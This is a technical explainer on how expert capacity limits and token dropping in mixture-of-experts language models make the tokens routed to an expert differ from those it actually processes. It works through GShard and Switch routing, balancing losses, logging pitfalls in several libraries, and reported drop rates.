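# How expert capacity limits and token dropping distort routing statistics in mixture-of-experts models

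## What is an expert's capacity, and what happens to a token that does not fit?

A mixture-of-experts layer in a neural network contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and applies only a few of them to each piece of input, or token. A model can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces the idea back to the early 1990s. Researchers who want to know what an expert does often begin by counting which tokens the layer routes to it. In many implementations, however, an expert can process only a limited number of tokens at a time, and any tokens beyond that limit skip the expert. Statistics on the tokens routed to an expert can therefore mislead researchers about which tokens it processed.

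### Experts, routers and gate values

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector x. The vector passes through a stack of transformer blocks, each with two main parts. Self-attention mixes in information from other tokens. A feed-forward network (FFN) then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts have a residual connection, a path that carries the input around the part and adds it to the output, so the feed-forward step turns x into x + FFN(x). (Real blocks also normalise the vector before or after this step. That makes no difference to the argument, and the equations omit it.)

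A mixture-of-experts layer takes the place of the feed-forward network. It has E experts, usually feed-forward networks themselves, and a router, a trained matrix W that gives every expert a score for every token. A softmax turns the scores h(x) = Wx into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{h_j(x)}}$$

The number p_i(x) is the gate value of expert i for that token. Under top-k routing the layer applies only the k experts with the highest gate values, a set written T, and weights their outputs by those values. With the residual connection included, the token leaves as

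$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in T} p_i(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x)$$

The gate value p_i(x) ranks the experts and scales the outputs of the selected ones. The router learns through this scaling, because multiplying by p_i(x) passes a gradient and the discrete top-k selection does not.

An assignment is a pairing of a token with one of its chosen experts, so each token has k assignments. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used k = 2 in a translation model with 600 billion parameters and 2,048 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the scheme to k = 1. Most later capacity rules derive from these two designs.

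### Why anyone counts assignments

The router's decision is a short list of integers, which makes it appealing to study. Fedus, Dean and Zoph point out that an analyst can read off which experts a token went to instead of interpreting what may be trillions of numbers. They recount an early example from 2017, when Shazeer and colleagues identified one expert for words around innovation, one for the article "a" and one for synonyms of speed.

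Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such patterns. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, hold that an expert covers a scattered collection of fine-grained features instead of one coherent domain. They used a language model to test how well a written explanation of an expert predicts its activation. On gpt-oss-20b, explanations based on token counts scored 0.30, while those based on features from a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting activations into interpretable parts) scored 0.49. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as specialists in particular linguistic and semantic operations, rather than broad domain specialists or simple token processors.

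Whichever account is right, "the router sends these tokens to expert 9" implies "expert 9 processes these tokens" only if the expert had room for all of them. An expert's chosen set is the tokens whose top-k choices include it, and its processed set is the tokens it computed on. The two sets are the same when the expert has no capacity limit.

### Why an expert has a fixed number of places

The limit comes largely from hardware and compilers. In a large model, the experts sit on different devices, and each device needs a block of memory for the token vectors sent to its experts. Both designs targeted Google's TPU accelerators, where the shape of every tensor must be fixed when the program compiles. The 2020 preprint of *GShard* states the same requirement for XLA, the compiler involved. But routing happens while the program runs, so nobody knows in advance how many tokens each expert will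 receive. Both designs therefore give every expert the same fixed number of places for tokens.

Lepikhin and colleagues also used the cap, together with a load-balancing loss, to limit how many tokens go to the busy experts. If the layer simply follows the router, most tokens go to a few experts and the others learn little. A third reason for a cap, which applies on other hardware too, is that devices that exchange tokens must size their buffers for the worst case, and a cap makes the worst case predictable, according to the Kempner Institute's *Capacity and dispatch*, a documentation page for its training code. That code applies no cap by default, and the page advises leaving it off when all experts share one device.

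An expert's capacity C is the largest number of assignments it may process at once. For top-1 routing over N tokens, Fedus and colleagues define it as

$$C = \frac{N}{E} \times \text{capacity factor}$$

The fraction N/E is each expert's load if the tokens spread out evenly, and the capacity factor is the headroom above that. When each token has k assignments the even load is k times larger, and so is the capacity:

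$$C = \frac{kN}{E} \times \text{capacity factor}$$

With 4,096 tokens, 64 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 80 places under top-1 routing and 160 under top-2. The Kempner Institute's code rounds fractions up and guarantees at least one place. To interpret a capacity factor reported for a top-2 model, a reader needs to know whether the formula includes k, because 2.0 without k gives the same capacity as 1.0 with it.

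A capacity factor of 1.0 provides exactly as many places as there are assignments, which is enough only if the load is perfectly even, and it rarely is. A larger factor leaves out fewer tokens but uses more computation, memory and communication. Fedus and colleagues measured this tradeoff on a 128-expert model. Cutting the factor from 2.0 to 1.0 raised training speed from 860 to 1,000 examples per second, while quality after 100,000 steps fell only from −1.554 to −1.561 in negative log perplexity, where higher is better. Results like these help explain why engineers chose tight limits, which current software still offers. MaxText's *moe configuration*, a guide to an open-source training library from Google, gives 1.0 to 1.25 as the common range for its dropping mode, and NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts package* uses 1.0 in its example settings. MaxText also has dropless modes, which process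 every assignment, as does the MegaBlocks library.

### GShard's two passes

A capacity limit requires a dropping policy, a rule for which assignments to refuse once an expert is full. In GShard, this policy follows from the order in which the algorithm visits tokens.

Lepikhin and colleagues split a batch of N tokens into G equal groups of S = N/G tokens, and the algorithm handles each group separately. Each group has its own C = 2N/(G·E) places in every expert for its tokens to share. This is the formula above with k = 2 and a capacity factor of 1.0, applied to S tokens. The split saves time because devices can handle the groups in parallel, whereas a single pass through the whole batch would have left most devices idle.

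Within a group, the algorithm sets each expert's counter to zero and computes all gate values. Then it goes through the tokens twice.

In the first pass, the algorithm takes the tokens in order. For each one, it finds the two highest gate values, g1 and g2, and the experts they belong to, e1 and e2. It normalises g1 by dividing it by g1 + g2. If the counter of e1 is still below C, the token gets a place there and the normalised g1 becomes the weight on that expert's output. Otherwise the weight stays at zero. The counter goes up by one in both cases.

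The second pass starts again at the first token and handles second choices in the same way, continuing with the counters from the first pass. For each token, it also draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses e2 only if twice the normalised g2 exceeds that number. Since the normalised g2 is at most one half, 2·g2 is exactly the probability that the draw succeeds. A token with gate values of 0.6 and 0.2, which normalise to 0.75 and 0.25, passes the draw half the time. Lepikhin and colleagues argue that an expert with a very small weight adds little to the output, so skipping it saves room for other tokens. In small models, they saw far fewer tokens overflow with this rule.

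A small example shows how the passes interact. A group has four tokens and four experts, A to D, so each expert's capacity is C = 2·4/4 = 2. We assume that every random draw succeeds.

| Token | First choice | Second choice | Processed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A and B |
| 2 | A | C | A and C |
| 3 | A | B | no expert |
| 4 | B | A | B only |

In the first pass, tokens 1 and 2 fill expert A, leaving no room for token 3, and token 4 takes a place in B. In the second pass, token 1 takes the last place in B, so token 3 doesn't fit there either, and token 4 doesn't fit in A. Three of the eight assignments are dropped assignments, meaning the layer refused them because the expert was full. Token 3 lost both of its assignments, so it is a fully dropped token, which GShard calls "overflowed". Token 4 is last in the group but got into B before token 1 because all first choices are processed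 before any second choices.

The router assigned all four tokens to expert A, which processed only two of them. Expert C had one empty place and D had two. The group had eight places for eight assignments, but it dropped three of them.

Suppose the random draw for token 1's second choice fails. In the algorithm as printed, B's counter still rises from 1 to 2, so B is treated as full when token 3 arrives, even though one of its places is empty. In Google's released Mesh TensorFlow code, the function `_top_n_gating()` removes failed draws before it counts positions, so token 3 would get the place if its own draw succeeded. In both versions, a failed draw keeps a token out of an expert's processed set even if the expert has room. A GShard model's chosen and processed sets can therefore differ even when no expert overflows.

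Each group has a separate allowance, so balanced load over a whole batch does not prevent drops either. In a simpler top-1 case with two groups of 512 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.0, each expert has 64 places per group. If 100 tokens in the first group and 28 in the second choose the same expert, its total load is 128, exactly the even share. The layer still drops 36 assignments in the first group and leaves 36 places empty in the second.

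### Switch's cumulative sum

When k = 1, there are no second choices to place and no random draws, so one pass is enough. Fedus and colleagues give pseudocode that does this pass in a few tensor operations. It runs separately on each processor core, so the tokens on each core form a group.

The code builds a mask with one row per token and one column per expert, with a 1 where the token chose the expert and a 0 elsewhere. A cumulative sum down each column numbers the tokens that chose that expert, in order. The code then sets the mask to zero wherever a token's number exceeds the expert's capacity. The mask initially records which tokens chose each expert, but after this step it records only the tokens each expert processes.

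For one expert and six tokens, of which the first, third, fourth and sixth chose it, the steps run as follows with a capacity of 2:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask before the limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Position in the expert | 0 | – | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Mask after the limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Positions in this table start at 0, as they do in the released function `_switch_gating()`, whose sum excludes the current token. The sum in the published pseudocode includes the current token, so positions there start at 1. Because the code keeps only positions strictly below the capacity, each expert would process one token fewer than its stated capacity. In the example, the third token would also lose its place. The error matters little when an expert has 80 places, but someone who reimplements the layer from the paper to reproduce its routing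 would get slightly wrong sets of processed tokens.

The code builds a dispatch tensor from the trimmed mask, with an entry for every combination of token, expert and place. The entry is 1 if that token occupies that place in that expert and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the token vectors by this tensor copies each admitted vector into its place. The combine tensor has the gate value wherever the dispatch tensor has a 1. Multiplying the experts' outputs by it scales them by their gate values and returns them to the tokens' original positions.

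Places that no token occupies come out of the multiplication as rows of zeros, called padding, which the expert processes like any other rows. Fedus and colleagues call this inefficient but mathematically correct, because the combine tensor has no entry for an empty place and the expert's output there is not used. At a capacity factor of 1.25 there are five places for every four assignments, so at least 20 per cent of the places hold zeros even if the layer drops no assignments. An analyst who records an expert's input tensor directly has to discard these rows, or they will enter the averages as if they were tokens.

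Padding and dropping usually appear together, but they can be controlled separately. NVIDIA's package has one setting for the capacity factor and another, optional setting for padding each expert's input up to capacity.

### What the residual connection carries

In a Switch layer, a token that finds a place in its expert i leaves the layer as

$$x' = x + p_i(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_i(x)$$

If expert i is full, the mask sets the gate value to zero, the second term vanishes, and

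$$x' = x$$

A fully dropped token's vector goes on to the next block unchanged. The token stays in the sequence, so self-attention in later blocks still uses its vector, and the model still makes a prediction at that position. In GShard, only every other feed-forward layer is a mixture of experts, so the token passes through an ordinary feed-forward network in the next block. Some architectures reduce the effect of dropping within the layer itself. The Kempner Institute's code, for example, can add a shared expert that processes every token regardless of the top-k choice, so a token that loses all its chosen experts still gets the shared expert's output.

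Top-2 routing has an intermediate case. With ĝ for a normalised gate value, a GShard token that keeps both experts leaves as

$$x' = x + \hat g_1\,\mathrm{FFN}_{e1}(x) + \hat g_2\,\mathrm{FFN}_{e2}(x), \qquad \hat g_1 + \hat g_2 = 1$$

When one of a token's two assignments is dropped, that expert's term disappears from the output and the other term keeps its original weight. The token with gate values of 0.6 and 0.2 gets x + 0.75·FFN_e1(x) if its second expert is full, and x + 0.25·FFN_e2(x) if its first expert is full. If the algorithm normalised after the capacity check, the remaining expert would have a weight of 1 in both cases. Because it normalises before the check, the total weight on expert outputs shrinks, by three quarters when the first expert is full.

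The order of those two steps varies between implementations. In Google's Lingvo code, the function `top2_gating_on_logits` normalises before it counts positions only when the flag `legacy_mtf_behavior` is on. The flag doesn't change which experts are chosen, but it can change how much a partly dropped token receives from its remaining expert, so researchers who weight tokens by gate value need to know its setting.

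When a token assigned to an expert is dropped, the assignment has zero weight, so the expert receives no gradient from it during training. The expert's parameters therefore adapt only to the tokens it processes.

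## Do routing statistics count the tokens that chose an expert or those it processed?

Routing statistics can count either the tokens that chose an expert or those it processed, depending on where in the code the analyst reads them. Counting the router's output gives the tokens that chose each expert. Counting after the layer applies the capacity limit gives the tokens each expert processed. The difference consists of dropped assignments and any second choices that GShard's random draw excluded.

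Measuring one set of tokens and drawing conclusions about the other leads to errors. Claims about how the router selects experts depend on the tokens that chose each expert, while claims about what an expert computes, or which tokens shaped its parameters, depend on the tokens it processed.

### Sixteen tokens and four experts

For example, a group of 16 tokens is routed among four experts, A to D, with top-1 routing and a capacity factor of 1.0, so each expert can process 16/4 = 4 tokens. Eight tokens choose A, four choose B, three choose C and one chooses D. The eight that choose A are newlines and equals signs from source code. If experts accept tokens in order of arrival, as in Switch, A processes only the first four of its eight.

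| Order of arrival at A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | newline | newline | newline | = | newline | = | = | = |
| Gate value | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Processed | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The four experts process 4, 4, 3 and 1 tokens. The layer drops four of the 16 assignments, or 25 per cent, all of them to A. A chart of processed loads shows A and B as equally busy, although twice as many tokens chose A.

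A's apparent speciality also changes. Newlines are half of its chosen set but 75 per cent of its processed set. Weighting each token by its gate value doesn't close the gap. Newlines then make up 40 per cent of the chosen set and 65 per cent of the processed set, so they are a majority only in the processed set.

### The admission-rate formula

Let n_u and n_v be the numbers of tokens of two kinds, u and v, in an expert's chosen set, and m_u and m_v the numbers in its processed set. The admission rate of kind u is a_u = m_u/n_u, the share of its tokens that the expert processed. Substituting m_u = a_u·n_u, and the same for v, gives

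$$\frac{m_u}{m_v} = \frac{n_u}{n_v} \times \frac{a_u}{a_v}$$

The odds of the two kinds of token in the processed set equal their odds in the chosen set times the ratio of their admission rates. This identity holds for any capacity and any dropping policy, provided the expert processes only tokens that chose it. Expert A admitted three of the four newlines that chose it and one of the four equals signs, so the admission rates are 3/4 and 1/4. Their ratio is 3, so even odds in the chosen set become odds of 3 to 1 in the processed set.

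Odds are more convenient here than percentages, because the same ratio of admission rates changes a percentage by an amount that depends on its starting value. If an expert admits one kind of token at three times the rate of the others, that kind's share of the expert's set can rise from 50 to 75 per cent, from 10 to 25 per cent, or from 90 to 96 per cent.

Suppose now that dropping doesn't depend on the kind of token, for instance because the layer picks A's four tokens at random from the eight. Each token is then equally likely to be kept, so the expected number of newlines is two out of four, the same share as in the chosen set. This kind of dropping shrinks an expert's cluster of tokens without changing its expected make-up, while selective dropping changes both. However, a random pick of four would include three or more newlines 17 times in 70, or about 24 per cent of the time, so one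 group this small can't establish that a policy is selective.

A policy that drops tokens regardless of kind within each group can still drop one kind more often over a whole dataset. In the earlier example, the expert had 64 places in each of two groups, and 100 tokens chose it in one group and 28 in the other. If the 100 are all equals signs and the 28 are all newlines, no policy can favour one kind over the other within a group. But the expert processes 64 per cent of the equals signs and all of the newlines, so newlines make up 22 per cent (28/128) of the tokens that chose it and 30 per cent (28/92) of those it processed. This can happen whenever a kind of token is concentrated in the groups where its expert overflows.

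The share of an expert's chosen tokens that the layer dropped, d, limits how much the mix of token kinds can differ between the chosen set and the processed set. If a kind has share p of the chosen set, its share of the processed set must be between (p − d)/(1 − d) and p/(1 − d), cut off at 0 and 1. With d = 1 per cent, a kind that makes up half of the chosen set makes up between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the processed set, but a kind that makes up only 1 per cent of the chosen set could be missing from the processed set. For expert A, d is 50 per cent and the limits are 0 and 100 per cent, so the chosen set alone gives no useful information about the balance of newlines and equals signs in the processed set.

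### Destinations, loads and pairs of experts

Researchers also ask the reverse question, where tokens of one kind go. By the same algebra, the odds that expert i rather than expert j processed a token of that kind equal the odds that the token chose i rather than j, times the ratio of i's admission rate to j's for that kind. Dropping distorts this comparison even when it ignores the kind of token, because an overloaded expert admits a smaller share of every kind than an expert with room. If 60 commas choose an expert that admits half its tokens at random and 40 choose one that admits all of them, the experts process 30 and 40 commas, so commas seem to go mainly to the second expert even though more of them chose the first.

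The statistic also depends on the denominator. Suppose the only equals signs in the 16-token group are the four that chose A. Then 100 per cent of the group's equals signs chose A, and A processed 25 per cent of them. A's share of the equals signs that any expert processed is also 100 per cent, because that denominator excludes the three that were fully dropped.

Under top-1 routing, an expert that n tokens in a group chose processes the smaller of n and C, so a bar of height C in a load histogram may represent more than C choices. From the loads 4, 4, 3 and 1 and the total of 16, an analyst can work out that four tokens are missing, but not how many of them chose A and how many chose B, because both experts are full. The ratio of the busiest expert's load to the average load, a common measure of imbalance, is 2.0 for choices but 1.33 for processed tokens.

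Co-activation measures how often two experts are both among a token's top-k choices, so it exists only when k is at least 2. A pair remains after the capacity limit is applied only if neither assignment is dropped. In the earlier example with four tokens and top-2 routing, three tokens chose A and B together and one chose A and C. After the limit, each pair had one token left, so the ratio between them fell from 3 to 1 to an even split. The analyst has to count each pair's admission rate directly. Multiplying the two experts' separate rates would assume that admission to one is independent of admission to the other, but a token late in the group is more likely to be dropped by both.

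GShard's random draw also affects which tokens an expert processes, because it favours second choices with large gate values. If the expert has room, it processes on average 80 per cent of the tokens with a normalised second gate value of 0.4, and 20 per cent of those with a value of 0.1. If an expert is the second choice for two kinds of token, and one kind gives it larger gate values, that kind will make up a larger share of the tokens it processes than of the tokens that chose it.

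### Where each count sits in the code

The pseudocode from Fedus and colleagues contains three possible sources for a load chart. The variable `expert_index` holds each token's highest-scoring expert, so it counts choices. The dispatch tensor, built after the capacity test, counts processed tokens. `expert_inputs`, the buffer of vectors that the experts receive, also includes the padding. In the 16-token example, they give these loads:

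| What the analyst counts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries of `expert_index` | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Nonzero entries of the dispatch tensor | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Rows of `expert_inputs` | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last row of the table looks like perfect balance, but it counts the capacity. Four of its 16 rows are padding.

A variable's name often doesn't show which count it holds. The same pseudocode trims `expert_mask` in place, so moving a logging statement by one line can change which count it records. In GShard, Lepikhin and colleagues derive `dispatch_mask` from the combine weights by setting every nonzero weight to 1, so it records processed tokens. The documentation for Megatron Core, an NVIDIA training library, uses the term "masked routing map" for one of the router's outputs, which could mean the top-k selection before or after a capacity limit. The analyst has to read the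 code to find out.

The *Switch Transformer* teaching implementation on labml.ai avoids some of this ambiguity by separately returning the number of tokens routed to each expert and the number dropped. These totals are enough to describe load, but they don't show what mix of tokens each expert processed, because that depends on which tokens the layer dropped.

### Balancing losses count choices

During training, a load-balancing loss discourages the router from overusing a few experts. Switch adds this term to the model's ordinary loss:

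$$\alpha \cdot E \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

P_i is the average gate value of expert i over all tokens, including those that chose other experts, and α sets the strength of the term. The formula for f_i counts the tokens for which expert i has the highest gate value, although Fedus and colleagues call f_i the fraction of tokens "dispatched" to expert i, which sounds like a count of processed tokens. The pseudocode matches the formula because it computes the loss before it applies the capacity limit to the mask.

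Counting choices makes sense for this purpose. The router receives a gradient through P_i but not through f_i, so f_i acts as a weight on the penalty for giving probability to expert i. In the 16-token example, the weights for A and B are 8/16 and 4/16, so the loss penalizes probability given to A twice as much. If f_i counted processed tokens, both weights would be 4/16, and the loss would no longer distinguish an overloaded expert from one that is exactly full.

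GShard's algorithm computes its loss between the two passes, from counters that include all first choices, even those refused for lack of capacity, but no second choices. In the four-token example, the loss uses counts of 3 for A and 1 for B. Counting only processed first choices would give 2 for A and 1 for B, and counting all first and second choices would give 4 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. Lepikhin and colleagues describe the counter in their text as "derived from top-2 operation", which could lead a reader to expect it to include both first and second choices.

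Later work still counts the tokens that chose each expert. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines f_i as the frequency with which the router selects expert i. MaxText also has a balancing method that adjusts a bias on each expert's score instead of using a loss, and it computes the adjustment from the top-k indices, which record the router's choices.

A training log that reports f_i is therefore evidence about the tokens that chose each expert. The loss value is weaker evidence about them. If the average gate values P_i are all equal, the sum of f_i P_i is 1/E for any f_i, so the loss is the same whether the choices are uneven or perfectly balanced.

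### How logs mislead

Some code labels dropped tokens with an expert that did not process them. MindNLP, a language-model library for the MindSpore framework, includes a version of Switch that takes the argmax of the mask after applying the capacity limit. A dropped token's row in that mask is all zeros, so every expert ties for the maximum. Ties usually go to the first index, which labels the token as expert 0's. If D is expert 0 in the 16-token example, the labels give it five tokens, more than any other expert, but three of those are equals signs that neither chose D nor were processed by it. The layer also returns the router's raw scores, and an argmax over those recovers the actual choices.

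Looking for vectors that the layer left unchanged would not find the dropped tokens in this code either. MindNLP's layer begins with a copy of its input, overwrites the rows that experts processed, and multiplies every row by the gate value. A dropped token's output is therefore its own input, scaled, instead of zero. A user quoted the same steps from Hugging Face's Transformers library in a PyTorch forum thread, *ONNX of switch transformer fails in a weird place*, along with the surrounding code, which normalises the vector first and adds the result to the residual. With x̃ for the normalised vector, a dropped token leaves as

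$$x' = x + p_i(x)\,\tilde{x}$$

where Switch as published would give x' = x.

Comments in code can be wrong about the dropping policy too. According to MindNLP's description of its router, it sorts tokens by router probability before it fills the experts, but the code below the description numbers tokens in sequence order without sorting them. An analyst who trusted the description would expect expert A to process the four equals signs, which have the highest gate values, but the code would give it three newlines and one equals sign.

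Averages over a mask can hide dropping completely. The top-k code in DeepSpeed, a training library, once ranked the tokens competing for each expert by raw scores when it should have used probabilities. DeepSpeed's *fix: topkgating major bug* reports typical averages from before the repair. The mask of choices averaged 0.0625, as did the mask of tokens within capacity. The combination of the two, which is the only one of the three masks that shows which tokens each expert processed, averaged 0.0059, so only about 9 per cent of the chosen assignments got through. Neither separate average could have exposed the fault, because a mask that marks k of E experts for every token always averages k/E, and one that marks C tokens for every expert always averages C divided by the number of tokens.

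Even a correct log of processed tokens applies only to the capacity of the run that produced it. Colossal-AI's *colossalai.nn.layer.moe.layers*, the documentation for another training library, lists a default capacity factor of 1.25 for training and 2.0 for evaluation. At 1.25, expert A would have room for five tokens, and four of the five it processed (80 per cent) would be newlines. At 2.0, it would have room for eight, process every token that chose it and show an even split. An analyst who ran the trained model in evaluation mode would see the even split and get the wrong idea of which tokens had trained the expert.

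Short test sentences may also show identical chosen and processed sets in a model that drops tokens on long documents. Hugging Face's documentation for Switch gives a default capacity of 64 tokens per expert, regardless of input length. MindNLP has the same default and allocates places within each sequence separately. Under these settings, a prompt of 64 tokens or fewer cannot overflow any expert, even if every token chooses the same one. With eight experts, a sequence of 512 tokens has a capacity factor of 1.0 and will drop tokens unless the load is perfectly even. Both libraries also have an option to ignore padding tokens, but it is off by default. Padding tokens are filler that brings sequences in a batch to equal length, and are different from the empty rows in an expert's buffer. An analyst who forgets to remove padding tokens will count them as choices.

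The training setup also doesn't determine which tokens an expert processes after release. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2026) applies capacity limits at inference to stop busy experts from delaying the rest. One variant made Mixtral-8×7B-Instruct 1.85 times faster, with an average performance gain of 0.2 per cent. An expert with the same weights can therefore process different sets of tokens on two servers. That variant also lets tokens consider additional experts before it enforces the limit, so an expert can process tokens that didn't originally choose it, and the admission-rate formula no longer covers all the tokens it processes.

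## How many tokens are dropped?

The chosen and processed sets differ mainly through dropped assignments, so an analyst needs to know how many there are. In a group of N tokens, let L_i be the number of assignments that choose expert i and C the expert's capacity. The expert refuses any excess over C. The tokens make kN assignments in total, so the drop rate is

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{E} \max(0,\; L_i - C)}{kN}$$

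In the earlier four-token example with top-2 routing, D is 3/8 (37.5 per cent), but only one of the four tokens (25 per cent) was fully dropped. Papers use "dropped tokens" for either quantity, and the two are equal only under top-1 routing.

The formula omits the dropping policy because the policy affects which assignments the layer drops but not how many, unless the layer can reroute dropped tokens to another expert. Expert capacity applies separately to each group, so the analyst has to calculate the excess in each group before summing.

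### What chance alone does to a balanced router

Some tokens are dropped even if the router is perfectly balanced on average because, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) points out, such a router still produces uneven loads in individual batches. The effect is easy to calculate if the router assigns each token independently and is equally likely to choose any expert.

Let m = kN/E be the mean load per expert in one group. With many experts, the load of any one of them approximately follows a Poisson distribution, with mean m and standard deviation √m. At a capacity factor of 1.0 the capacity is also m. The average excess over m is then about 0.4√m, where 0.4 is 1/√(2π), from the normal approximation. Dividing by the mean load gives

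$$D \approx \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{m}}$$

That is 10 per cent for 16 tokens per expert and 1.2 per cent for 1,024. Spare capacity helps a great deal, as the Poisson distribution shows:

| Mean load per expert in a group | Factor 1.0 | Factor 1.25 | Factor 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 9.9% | 2.3% | under 0.01% |
| 64 | 5.0% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 1,024 | 1.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

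The price of a factor of 2.0, which *Slicing and Dicing* calls common, is that at least half the places stay empty.

The mean load in the table is per group, so splitting a batch into more groups raises the drop rate. At a capacity factor of 1.0, a batch with 1,024 tokens per expert loses 1.2 per cent of its tokens if they all share one pool of places. Splitting the batch into 64 groups leaves 16 tokens per expert in each group and raises the loss to 10 per cent, with the same router and text. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) observe in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that larger groups give the routing algorithm more freedom and usually perform better, but require more computation.

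Real tokens aren't independent either. A group may hold a long stretch of source code or of one foreign language, and similar tokens tend to choose the same experts. If tokens come in runs of 16 that all make the same choice, a mean load of 1,024 tokens amounts to only 64 independent choices, and the layer drops 5.0 per cent of tokens at a capacity factor of 1.0, as in the row for 64.

The drop rate can be lower than chance alone would produce. If each kind of token reliably goes to its own expert and every group contains the same mix of kinds, loads vary less than the Poisson distribution predicts. Mixed text in small groups is rarely that even, so a drop rate well below the table's is a reason to check how the code counts dropped tokens.

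### The rates that researchers report

Fedus and colleagues write that their Switch models typically dropped under 1 per cent of tokens, and that they noticed no dependence on the number of experts. They trained with a balancing loss whose coefficient α was 0.01, chosen from a range of 0.00001 to 0.1. The figure describes their experiments in general, although the main comparison alone includes capacity factors of 1.0, 1.25 and 2.0. Staying under 1 per cent is much harder at lower capacity factors. With independent tokens, a balanced router needs about 30 tokens per expert in each group to do so at a factor of 1.25, and about 1,600 at a factor of 1.0.

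*ST-MoE* (2022), a study of how to train and fine-tune sparse models, reports that one fine-tuned model with a balancing loss dropped 0.3 per cent of tokens across all its expert layers. The model used a capacity factor of 1.25 in training and 2.0 in evaluation. The same experiments found that dropping up to 10 to 15 per cent of tokens did no material harm to fine-tuning quality, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model drops few tokens.

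The high rates come from image models with no spare capacity, where the experts had exactly as many places as there were tokens. Puigcerver and colleagues compared top-1 routing in these models with expert choice, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens. With 16 to 32 experts, a drop rate of about 15 per cent was common. With 100 to 1,000 experts, top-1 routing dropped up to about 25 per cent of tokens, and expert choice could drop more than 40 to 50 per cent in some layers.

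These percentages count tokens that no expert processed. Under expert choice, every place is filled and the layer rejects no assignments, but several experts may pick the same token and leave other tokens unpicked. If each expert picked its tokens at random, about 37 per cent would go unprocessed, because (1 − 1/E)^E is close to 1/e. The rates above that level fit Puigcerver and colleagues' explanation that most experts select the same tokens.

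They also found that dropping always grew with the number of experts when all else was equal, whereas Fedus and colleagues saw no such trend. Chance can account for at least part of the difference. In a group of fixed size, quadrupling the number of experts cuts the mean load to a quarter, which doubles the chance rate at a capacity factor of 1.0. With some spare capacity and a large mean load, the chance rate is close to zero for any number of experts, and the trend disappears.

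Raising the capacity factor slightly also reduced dropping in the image models. When Puigcerver and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 1.125, dropping went down "around ∼5%", which could mean to 5 per cent or by five percentage points. The second reading fits the chance calculation better, since the same change cuts the rate from 14.0 to 8.9 per cent for a balanced top-1 router with eight tokens per expert.

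A large capacity factor doesn't guarantee a low drop rate. When *Capacity-Aware Inference* imposed a factor of 2.0 on OLMoE-Instruct, an open language model, about 12 per cent of the load was dropped. Random variation in routing causes almost no drops at that factor unless groups are tiny or their tokens are strongly correlated, so nearly all of these drops come from experts that consistently receive a disproportionate share of the text's tokens.

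| Reported by | Model and routing | Capacity factor | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedus and colleagues | language, top-1, balancing loss | 1.0 to 2.0 | typically under 1% |
| *ST-MoE* | language, fine-tuned, balancing loss | 1.25 in training, 2.0 in evaluation | 0.3% |
| Puigcerver and colleagues | images, 16–32 experts | 1.0 | about 15% |
| Puigcerver and colleagues | images, top-1, 100–1,000 experts | 1.0 | up to about 25% |
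| Puigcerver and colleagues | images, expert choice, 100–1,000 experts | 1.0 | over 40–50% in some layers |
| *Capacity-Aware Inference* | OLMoE-Instruct, limit added at inference | 2.0 | about 12% |

These figures do not apply to models whose software enforces no capacity limit. NVIDIA's Megatron Core, for example, processes every assignment by default and enforces a limit only in an optional mode, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

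### How much capacity would prevent all drops?

A layer drops no tokens if its capacity factor is at least the busiest expert's load divided by the mean load. In *Tutel*, which describes a system for training mixture-of-experts models, Hwang, Cui and colleagues (2022) tracked the capacity that image models needed at each training step. It changed by a factor of up to 4.38 within a single training run and differed between layers. Gale, Narayanan and colleagues (2022) summarise the same measurements in *MegaBlocks*, reporting that some models needed capacity factors as high as 11 and that in others the required factor spiked unpredictably.

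A required capacity factor of 11 describes the peak load on a single expert, and the drop rate it implies depends on the number of experts. If one expert in a layer of 32 has 11 times the mean load, it receives 34 per cent of all assignments, and a layer with a capacity factor of 1.25 must drop at least 30 per cent of all assignments. In a layer of 256 experts, the same overload means dropping at least 3.8 per cent.

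Hwang and colleagues recorded these swings in models that already had a balancing loss, with its weight set to give the best accuracy. In a 32-expert image classifier with no capacity limit, raising that weight from 0.01 to 1.0 reduced accuracy from 37.78 to 34.71 per cent. Developers therefore have a reason to accept some imbalance.

The balancing loss can be low even when loads are uneven. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call "Token Gerrymandering", in which the loss improves while the imbalance grows. They support this with an analytic example and one training run.

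An example with two experts shows that the Switch loss permits this. Suppose 60 per cent of tokens narrowly prefer A, with gate values of 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, and 40 per cent strongly prefer B, with 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The average gate values are 0.346 for A and 0.654 for B. The loss without α is 2 × (0.6 × 0.346 + 0.4 × 0.654) = 0.94, which is lower than the 1 that perfectly even routing gives. Yet the layer drops 10 per cent of its tokens at a capacity factor of 1.0.

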